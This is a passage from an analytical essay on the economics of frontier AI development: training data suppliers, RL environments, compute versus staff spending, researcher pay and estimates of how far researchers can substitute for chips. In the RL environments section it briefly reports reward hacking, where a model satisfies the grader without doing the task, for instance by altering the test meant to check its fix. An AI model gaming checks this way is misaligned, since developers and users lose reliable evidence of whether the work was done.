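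Qwen 2.5, an older model of the same size with private training data, still led Olmo 3 by 8.6 points in programming and 7.7 in science knowledge. But in mathematics, a January 2026 version of LLM360's fully open K2-V2 scored 72.9 compared with 64.7 for Qwen 2.5, though K2-V2 has about twice as many weights.

### Experts, practice tasks and users

The web mostly contains finished work, and much professional work never reaches it. Companies therefore pay specialists to write questions and answers and to grade a model's attempts. Mercor, a three-year-old company, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

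Companies also need reinforcement-learning environments, where models practise tasks such as filing a report in an imitation of Salesforce, a program for keeping customer records. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, laboratories outsource much of the work of building these imitations because it takes a lot of routine programming. In TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, an investor says that all the big laboratories build environments themselves while also looking for outside suppliers.

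The grader is harder to get right. Barber and Denain, in *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, interviewed 18 people from suppliers and AI laboratories. A leading concern was reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of fixes, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality as they hire more people to write tasks. Many loopholes presumably appear only when a strong model practises on the task, so that model's developer is in the best position to find them. The developer also learns which tasks improved the model.

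Products supply data too. When a user rejects a piece of code or asks the same question again, the developer learns where its model fails. Outsiders can get a small sample from public collections such as WildChat, a set of about a million chatbot conversations that Ai2 used for its quality filter. A newcomer needs a product that people want before it can collect records on the scale of the large chatbots. Even successful companies can't keep all the data their products generate, because business customers often refuse to let them.

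The table shows roughly what a rival could obtain at each step.

| Step | Public | For sale | Usually private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | Common Crawl, Ai2's PDFs | Licences to archives | Older crawls, scanned books |
| Extracting and deduplicating | Good free programs | Little that a rival needs | Fixes for unusual sources |
| Filtering | Classifiers and filtered datasets | Ready-made collections | The company's own classifiers |
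| Setting the mixture | Ai2's method and proportions | Very little | Proportions and failed trials |
| Synthetic data | Many datasets and recipes | Access to strong models | The best recipes and their test results |
| Expert answers | Modest collections | Experts' time | Instructions to experts, results |
| Environments | Open hubs | Standard and custom tasks | In-house tasks and graders |
| Product use | Samples of conversations | Very little | Most user records |

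### The market for expert data

Surge, a data-labelling company, reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, according to Dataconomy (2025). SemiAnalysis puts the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion. Turing, which began by matching programmers with employers, sells to the same laboratories. If a rumour that willdepue repeats is correct, Mercor has grown fastest of all, to about $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract.

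The figures for environments are less reliable. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments together in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, though the amount is rising fast. Wing has invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, so it had no obvious reason to understate the market. Its estimate leaves out other kinds of environment, but Anthropic's actual spending in 2025 was probably well below the amount it had discussed.

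New suppliers are entering the market while larger ones buy competitors. Dataconomy reports that Mechanize, a start-up said to be working with Anthropic, offered engineers up to $500,000 a year. The same article describes an open hub where Prime Intellect offers smaller developers ready-made environments and sells the compute to run them. According to Mayfield, another investor in Bespoke Labs, Mercor has bought Deeptune to expand its simulated environments.

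By willdepue's estimate, the laboratories together spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, a figure he expects to exceed $100 billion by 2030. The current figure is less than Anthropic alone spent on compute in the first half of 2026. If managers thought data was the better buy, they would presumably spend more on it. Either data is not the binding constraint, or suppliers can't produce much more of the right kind at short notice. The difficulty of quality control makes the second explanation plausible, but the estimate omits what companies spend on data internally.

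### Do shared suppliers spread know-how?

In June 2025 Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, which had worked for Meta's main rivals. The press soon reported that Google planned to stop using Scale and that OpenAI was winding down its work with the company. SemiAnalysis now says Meta has mostly absorbed Scale.

A data supplier can tell from a customer's orders which skills the customer's next model lacks and what the customer considers a good answer. Labs had accepted this risk while Scale was independent, so the prospect of Meta, a rival, owning nearly half of it seems to have changed their minds. They may also have disliked sending money to Meta, or doubted that Scale would still give them its best people. Their departures suggest that a large customer can replace a supplier, and OpenAI has stayed at the frontier since leaving Scale.

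A data supplier can spread knowledge between laboratories without revealing a client's secrets. People who have designed difficult legal tasks for one laboratory will probably design better ones for the next, and willdepue thinks established suppliers gain from knowing early what the market will want. But suppliers often don't learn how their data affected the model. The laser builders Collins studied could not learn from intermediaries who had never made a laser work, and a supplier that has never trained a frontier model has a similar gap. It can tell a laboratory a good deal about what data to collect, but much less about how to mix the data or when to use it in training.

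A break-in at a supplier could expose more. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects software to AI services. Mercor confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Nolan reports that another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the hackers might also have reached customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

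Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its datasets, according to Benzinga. None of these reports shows that a competing lab received or used the material. The breach is evidence that one supplier can hold sensitive information about several rivals, but we can infer little from it about how much a rival could learn from that information.

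### How long does an advantage last?

willdepue argues that data will be a major lasting advantage because every company can buy the same chips, but not the same data. On this account, frontier models have felt alike because companies trained them on much the same internet, and they will diverge as private collections grow. The essay credits careful data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity at the time. It also credits dedicated research teams, however, so the examples can't separate the value of the data from the skill of the people who chose it.

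A well-funded rival can still get a long way in a few months. It can download the tools and the web text, follow public recipes for synthetic data and hire the same suppliers as everyone else. Mercor's rapid growth shows how quickly a supplier can recruit experts when customers are willing to pay. A stock of data also loses value over time because, as willdepue accepts, the kind of data laboratories need changes constantly. Tasks that were hard enough to train last year's model may do little to improve the next one.

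User records and the results of private tests are harder to replace. A company that has tried thousands of tasks on its own models knows which ones helped, while a rival that buys similar tasks must find this out for itself, which takes researchers and compute as well as money. An advantage in data is therefore likely to last longest where it depends on a company's people, products or experiments.

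Better algorithms could make the data itself less scarce. willdepue estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. The amount shrinks quickly if a developer is selective. Li and colleagues, for example, kept only 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in their pool. If a new method let a model learn as much from one token as it used to learn from two, those 3.8 trillion tokens would be as useful as 7.6 trillion were before. Economists call such progress data-augmenting.

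*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind, which implies that data will not become a bottleneck. It also cites work that takes the opposite view. The argument is most convincing for ordinary text, where models can learn more from a large existing stock, and weaker for skills that nobody has recorded. As willdepue points out, no method can extract a company's undocumented procedures from text that doesn't contain them. A model might still work some of them out for itself. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms while a lack of data limits its usefulness in other kinds of work.

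## What do surveys, budgets and pay say about the scarcest input?

When CSET surveyed AI researchers in 2022, most respondents ranked people ahead of chips as a limit on AI research. Company accounts give a different impression, because compute takes up most of the spending. But a few researchers now earn very high pay, which suggests that their skills are scarce.

### What researchers told CSET in 2022

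According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), the CSET team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people who worked on AI in industry. It sent most invitations in June 2022. In all, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it. Of those who finished, 67 per cent worked in universities and 29 per cent in industry. The project's code archive, CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, confirms that CSET's 2023 report and the 2024 paper draw on the same answers, so their findings aren't independent.

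| Percentage of respondents who | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it very or extremely important to their most significant recent project | 90 | 52 | 51 |
| Would spend on it first if their budget doubled | 52 | About 20 | About 20 |
| Strongly agreed that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32 | 59 | 47 |
| Strongly agreed that it would do so in the next decade | 35 | 40 | 44 |

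The answers in the first row are weak evidence of scarcity, because respondents rated each factor separately and a project can depend heavily on something plentiful. The budget question is better evidence of the binding constraint because it is about what a researcher would buy next. But the answer also depends on who pays for what. Among academics, 82 per cent used computers on their own premises, and 46 per cent used nothing else. In many cases the university had presumably already paid for the chips, while the researcher would have to pay another programmer from the grant.

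The respondents credited past progress mainly to compute, but expected better algorithms to matter most in future. While 31 per cent strongly agreed that algorithms had driven progress over the past decade, 53 per cent strongly agreed that they would do so over the next.

Researchers also said that they rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Although 43 per cent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Researchers may choose projects to suit the compute they have, which would explain both results. Members of the CSET team told AIhub that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields that need less of it. The survey doesn't show what those academics would have worked on with more compute.

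The main exception was heavy users, who worried more about getting enough compute in future and were more likely to make it their top budget priority, according to CSET. Academics near the top of the range of compute use worried most. The highest group began at just over 50,000 chip-hours for a respondent's largest project. Hugging Face later used about three times that on tests and debugging alone for SmolLM3, a small model by current standards. Gelles and colleagues accept that a lack of compute was holding back more general models, but argue that this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority would have included the people building frontier models.

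The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it closed a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET doesn't appear to have repeated it, and the survey it once said it was preparing with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI seems to have been this one.

Gelles and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would speed up progress by at least half. The study had no equivalent question about unlimited talent, so it doesn't show which input the experts considered scarcer.

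### How companies divide their spending

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their prospectuses, while those for Anthropic rely on press reports. The table gives these figures as shares of each developer's spending.

| Type of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
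| Research and development compute, including final training runs | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs, and it probably underestimated both. It started from a projected loss that excluded depreciation and may also have excluded pay in shares. Anthropic has since filed a prospectus, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which imply costs of about $12.65 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for compute, $6.8 billion, still looks plausible, because Anthropic spent $4.38 billion in the first nine months and its spending was rising quickly. If that estimate is right, staff and other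 costs were nearly half of the total.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a research site for investors. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts the company's staff costs for the same period at $4.8 billion, so it spent nearly four dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar on staff.

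Much of that compute served customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, a little under twice the staff costs for those months. MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 3 and 2.5 times as much on research and development compute as on staff. These ratios don't compare researchers' pay with the cost of the chips they use, because the staff costs also cover people such as salespeople and lawyers.

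Compute can take most of the budget without being the binding constraint, as in the toy laboratory. Companies also commit to much of this spending years ahead, so a year's accounts partly reflect what managers earlier expected to need. Anthropic, for example, has purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

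The accounts also don't clearly separate spending on people from spending on compute. When a laboratory pays Mercor for expert answers, much of the money goes to human work, but the experts are not on the laboratory's staff. Epoch AI tries to exclude data contractors from its staff counts and warns that companies differ in what they outsource.

Some spending on compute now pays for work that employees used to do. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs in April 2026. Those staff costs exclude pay in shares, and customer prices overstate what Anthropic spends on running Claude for itself because they are several times the cost of serving customers.

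### What the research compute buys

Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 9.6 per cent of research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they compared a year of reported spending with the models released over a year that began one quarter later, since a company pays for research before the model comes out. They converted the operations used in training into dollars using assumptions about how busy the chips were and what they cost per hour.

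MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimated that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. That calculation excludes the models' final runs but not the research behind them, so the true share for the rest of the company's work was probably higher.

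The broad pattern holds despite this uncertainty. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on experiments, artificial data and other work outside its final training runs. People had to decide which of that work was worth doing, so good judgement could save a lot of compute. But exploration on that scale also required billions of dollars' worth of chip time.

### Are companies buying more people or paying more for them?

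When companies spend more on an input that is easy to find, they mostly get more of it. If the supply is nearly fixed, the extra spending mostly raises the price. Growth in staff numbers and pay can therefore give some idea of how scarce people are.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its headcount therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year on average. Staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 times those of a year earlier. If headcount grew at its average pace over that year, the cost per employee rose by roughly 30 per cent, and most of the extra money went on additional people.

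This is evidence against a general shortage of people a frontier company would want to hire. It is weaker evidence against a shortage of experienced researchers, since many of the new employees presumably sell or support products. Anthropic's record may also be unusual, because a company can recruit more easily when its shares are rising fast.

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI, and faster than Anthropic's staff, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Compute also shows a clearer sign of shortage. Anthropic blamed a lower profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than its usual supply, Sacra reports. A company with enough chips would have little reason to pay extra for more at short notice. However, the figures don't separate out how much of the expensive compute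 went to research.

### What AI researchers earn

Typical research salaries are hard to establish because Anthropic doesn't publish them and company accounts combine researchers with other employees. Anthropic's staff costs for the third quarter of 2026 were about $1.7 billion, or about $107,000 per employee per month, equivalent to $1.3 million a year. As TechRadar points out, the average employee takes home much less. The total includes payroll taxes and benefits, and about $1.1 billion of it was pay in shares. Without the shares, the cost was about $460,000 per employee a year.

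Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, writes that competition has pushed total pay for top AI talent above $1 million a year. The largest package Kabir mentions was Meta's offer to one researcher, reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Such packages usually pay out in shares over several years, and the researcher left in September 2026 after a year, so he or she probably received only part of the reported sum.

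The Chinese figures are much smaller, even though they cover whole companies. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in nine months and Z.ai spent $72 million in six, which together is about an eighth of the reported value of the Meta package. The comparison is loose because the package presumably covered several years. The lower totals could also reflect lower salaries, smaller workforces or both. Still, they show that a company can release competitive models with a wage bill far below what one American rival was apparently prepared to offer one person.

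Pay in shares is also hard to compare with spending on compute. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to use them, about five times what the company spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. That figure overstates what Anthropic had to offer to attract these people, because most of the gain probably came from the rise in the company's value after it granted the options. Holders could buy shares at an average of $2.89 each, and in April some sold theirs for about $25.91.

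Anthropic had not yet recorded other share awards in its accounts. IBTimes UK reports that these would have added $2.9 billion to its staff costs if it had gone public on 30 June. That is nearly as much as the staff costs it recorded for the first half of the year, although some of the awards dated from earlier periods. The gap between staff and compute costs is therefore smaller than it first appears.

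### Why costly chips and very high pay go together

A researcher's value to a company depends partly on how much compute that person directs. Suppose someone's judgement had let OpenAI avoid 1 per cent of the $4.5 billion it spent on exploration in 2024. The company would have saved $45 million, or could have used those chips for other experiments. If two companies believed the same person could do this for them, each would have reason to bid tens of millions of dollars.

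Companies' bids for a researcher would rise with their spending on compute even if the researcher got no better and the skill became no rarer. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. A researcher who saved 1 per cent of even a fifth of that would save the company $100 million. In this example, pay is high because companies spend so much on chips, so high pay can't be evidence that chips matter less.

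High pay suggests that employers think a skill is rare and expect rivals to bid for it. It is weaker evidence that the skill limits progress across the industry. A company may pay partly for what a recruit knows about a rival's secret plans, not only for lasting skill. It may want to keep the person away from a competitor, or hope that a famous name will attract investors and other researchers. It may also misjudge the person, because it must make the offer before seeing the work.

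A budget share depends on both the price of an input and how much of it a company buys, while a pay package is the price of one person's work. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. The reported value of the Meta package would have covered just over nine days of that spending. A company could pay several people that much and still spend most of its money on compute.

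To learn which input was scarcer, we would need to compare what the same company could have achieved with a few more experienced researchers and with a few more days of compute. CSET's question about a doubled budget came closest to this, but CSET surveyed the whole field in 2022, and few respondents had trained a large model.

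## Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A company that can't get more chips may still be able to hire more researchers. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate it for frontier AI companies. They got two estimates from the same data, one implying that researchers and chips replace each other easily and the other implying that they hardly do at all.

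### The production function

A production function is a formula that relates inputs to output. Here the inputs are K, the compute a company uses for research, and H, the number of people it employs. The output, F, is research effort, meaning the amount of useful research that gets done. If ρ stands for (σ − 1)/σ, the formula is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Economists call F a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same however much of each input the company has. Doubling both inputs doubles F.

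Inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1. When σ is close to zero, only the scarcer input matters, as in the toy laboratory. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1−γ), and adding more of either input always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. When σ is very large, a fixed amount of compute can replace a researcher, however few researchers are left.

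Research effort, F, in turn improves algorithms. Whitfill and Wu write the speed of improvement as θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the current quality of the company's algorithms and θ is a scaling factor. If φ is above 1, each further percentage improvement is easier to find than the last, and if it is below 1, each is harder. λ is at most 1 and allows for people duplicating work or getting in each other's way. Estimating σ requires only the formula for F.

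### How prices can reveal the elasticity

Nobody can observe F directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what companies buy. Suppose a person costs w and a unit of compute costs r. A company that wants a given amount of research effort will look for the mix with the lowest total cost, wH + rK. At that mix, the last dollar spent on people adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. In symbols:

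(∂F/∂H)/w = (∂F/∂K)/r

The term ∂F/∂H is the extra research effort from one more person, and ∂F/∂K is the extra effort from one more unit of compute. In the CES function they equal (1 − γ)(F/H)^(1/σ) and γ(F/K)^(1/σ). Substituting these and rearranging gives:

w/r = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/H)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and solving for compute per person gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln[γ/(1 − γ)]

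The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a straight line. Suppose people become twice as expensive relative to compute. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per person as before, and compute takes a larger share of its budget even though it is now relatively cheaper. If σ is 0.5, the company uses only 1.4 times as much compute per person, and compute's share of the budget falls.

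### Two answers from the same data

The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepMind accounts for 11 of them. Whitfill and Wu allow each company its own constant, in case some are more productive than others. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so on this evidence people and compute are strong substitutes.

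But a researcher who is trying to improve a very large model may need larger experiments than one who is working on a small model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They define this number as E = xK/T, where T is the compute the company uses to train its models. The factor x is how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K in the production function changes the equation to:

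ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + a constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

For example, suppose the price of chip time falls to a tenth while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company ends up using 100 times as much research compute. Compute per person has risen 100-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2 when measured by compute. Now suppose the company's training runs have also grown 100-fold. It can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. Experiments per person haven't changed despite the tenfold price rise, so σ is zero when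 measured by experiments. In the real data, compute likewise became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did.

### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. The Information, a news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time, because the equation depends only on changes. It may have changed as the companies grew, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no one has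 published estimates of this spending over time.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the almost perfect fit to the data isn't surprising. The estimate of σ depends only on whether companies with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when people were more expensive relative to compute.

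The figures for people are also rough. The staff numbers include all employees, from researchers to salespeople. If the share of researchers fell as companies built products, compute per researcher rose faster than the data suggest, and 2.58 is too low. Company accounts give wages only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay. The 2.58 figure is too high if pay in shares grew faster than salaries, because people then became more expensive than estimated.

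They also repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Version of the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

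Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is the only estimate in its column below 1. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is consistent with an elasticity of 1 but far from 2.58. The case for strong substitution therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu argue for the near-frontier version on the grounds that adding training compute to the equation greatly changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute would probably have changed the estimate even if it were. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

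### What ten times as many researchers would achieve

The two answers differ greatly in practice. Suppose people and compute have equal weights (γ = 0.5) and each is measured in units that make its starting amount 1, so research effort also starts at 1. If the company then has ten times as many researchers but no more chips, research effort becomes F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At an elasticity of 2.58, ρ is about 0.61 and 10^ρ is about 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising this to the power 1/ρ gives about 4.6. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The last column of the table gives the limit as the number of researchers goes to infinity.

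| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | About 325 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A value of 0.5 is worth including because it falls in the range economists find for ordinary machinery and workers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but adds that the estimate isn't about AI. At 0.5, hiring could at most double the company's research effort.

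The limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay about using AI systems as researchers, calculates that an unlimited supply of them would speed up progress about 30-fold if the elasticity were about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). Adding researchers can therefore speed up progress a lot even if researchers and chips are complements. Whether the elasticity is 0.9 or 0.1 matters much more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

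The effect of adding researchers also depends on the weight given to compute. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used data on 151 computer-vision models to estimate how heavily AI research depends on computing equipment. They concluded that a competitive firm using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. If compute has three-quarters of the weight instead of half, ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 2.6 at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, but by only 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5.

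### Do better algorithms depend on scale?

The near-frontier version is right only if experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found little sign that new algorithms had changed how quickly performance improves with compute. Gundlach and colleagues investigated where the gains had come from.

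In one study, researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements they tested made the model less than twice as efficient. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, the improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

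Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Undoing the improvements made to Transformers since 2017 hardly affected the trend.

If these trends hold up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for training a notable model in 2023, the early Transformer was 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. The team calculated that a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text added a further factor of 3.7. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360. The gains from the Transformer and the better rule, which both grew with scale, account for 88 per cent of that total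 on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20.

These figures come from a very long extrapolation, since 1.3 × 10²² is about a million times the compute at which the fitted trends begin. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The team ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning, and its total still differs from the earlier estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Still, if most progress has come from ideas that are worth more at large scale, a company with few chips gains less from them. It may also reject a good idea because the benefit looks small in a small test.

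The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is a partial example. An influential 2020 version recommended too little text for large models. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models used in the original experiments and partly to mistakes such as not counting some of the weights. More chips would have helped by allowing larger experiments, but avoiding the other mistakes required more careful work.

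The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that skilled people can replace some large experiments. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million weights by measuring a trend instead of comparing single scores. They had hindsight, but a team looking for such trends might recognize a promising idea with little compute. The need for scale probably also differs by type of research. In DataComp-LM, small models reliably indicated which datasets were better, so work on data may need fewer large experiments than work on network design.

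Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. Researchers who knew that their supply of chips was fixed might look for and find different algorithms. If so, the historical record understates what more researchers could do without more chips.

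### How to measure it directly

Between 2014 and 2024, prices, staff numbers and training runs changed together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes a similar experiment with compute budgets, as well as tests of how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones.

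For example, a company could ask several dozen teams to reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score. Some teams would get ten times as many people, some ten times as much compute, and some both. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company would also have to vary the size of the model each team worked on. If teams with a model ten times as large needed ten times as much experimental compute to make the same progress, the near-frontier version would be right. If they needed no more compute than teams with the smaller model, the version that uses raw compute would be better.

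The company would need to vary researchers' experience as well. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as identical, but ten new recruits may contribute less than one person who has seen several large training runs through. If the experiment added only recruits, a shortage of experienced people could look like a shortage of chips.

Such an experiment would be very expensive. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a frontier-sized training run can show whether an idea works at the frontier, and few organizations can afford one as a test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some human labour with AI systems. It would then be cheap to vary the amount of labour, but the result might not apply to people.

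Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The third question is needed because doubling everything may not double progress if teams duplicate each other's work. These questions are about what the extra resources would achieve, whereas CSET's question about a doubled budget was about what the respondent would buy.

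The survey may not work well if it asks about only a doubling of researchers. With equal weights and no duplication, twice the researchers would raise progress by 47 per cent at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 33 per cent at 0.5, and few managers could reliably tell these apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the answers much better, because progress would rise 4.6-fold at the higher elasticity and 1.8-fold at the lower, but managers would be guessing about something they had never seen.

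## Can a company with ample chips buy the know-how it lacks?

The records of Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab suggest that a rich company can buy much of the know-how it lacks within a year or two. Meta had plenty of chips in 2025 but a disappointing model, and spent heavily on researchers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought chips and people at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, began with the people and had to raise money for everything else. The effect of hiring is hard to isolate because a rich company usually adds chips as well. No company has published an experiment that gave some research teams more chips and others more experienced people, so these records are the nearest substitute.

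### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that the Llama models lagged behind the rest of the industry. Meta's engineers already had experience operating large clusters, having kept a very large one running a year earlier to train Llama 3. Meta's weakness was therefore probably in its choice of data and methods, or in how it ran the project.

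That summer Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and began recruiting from its rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to leading researchers and offered them enormous pay. He also promised the new division "industry-leading levels of compute", so Meta was changing both its talent and its compute at once.

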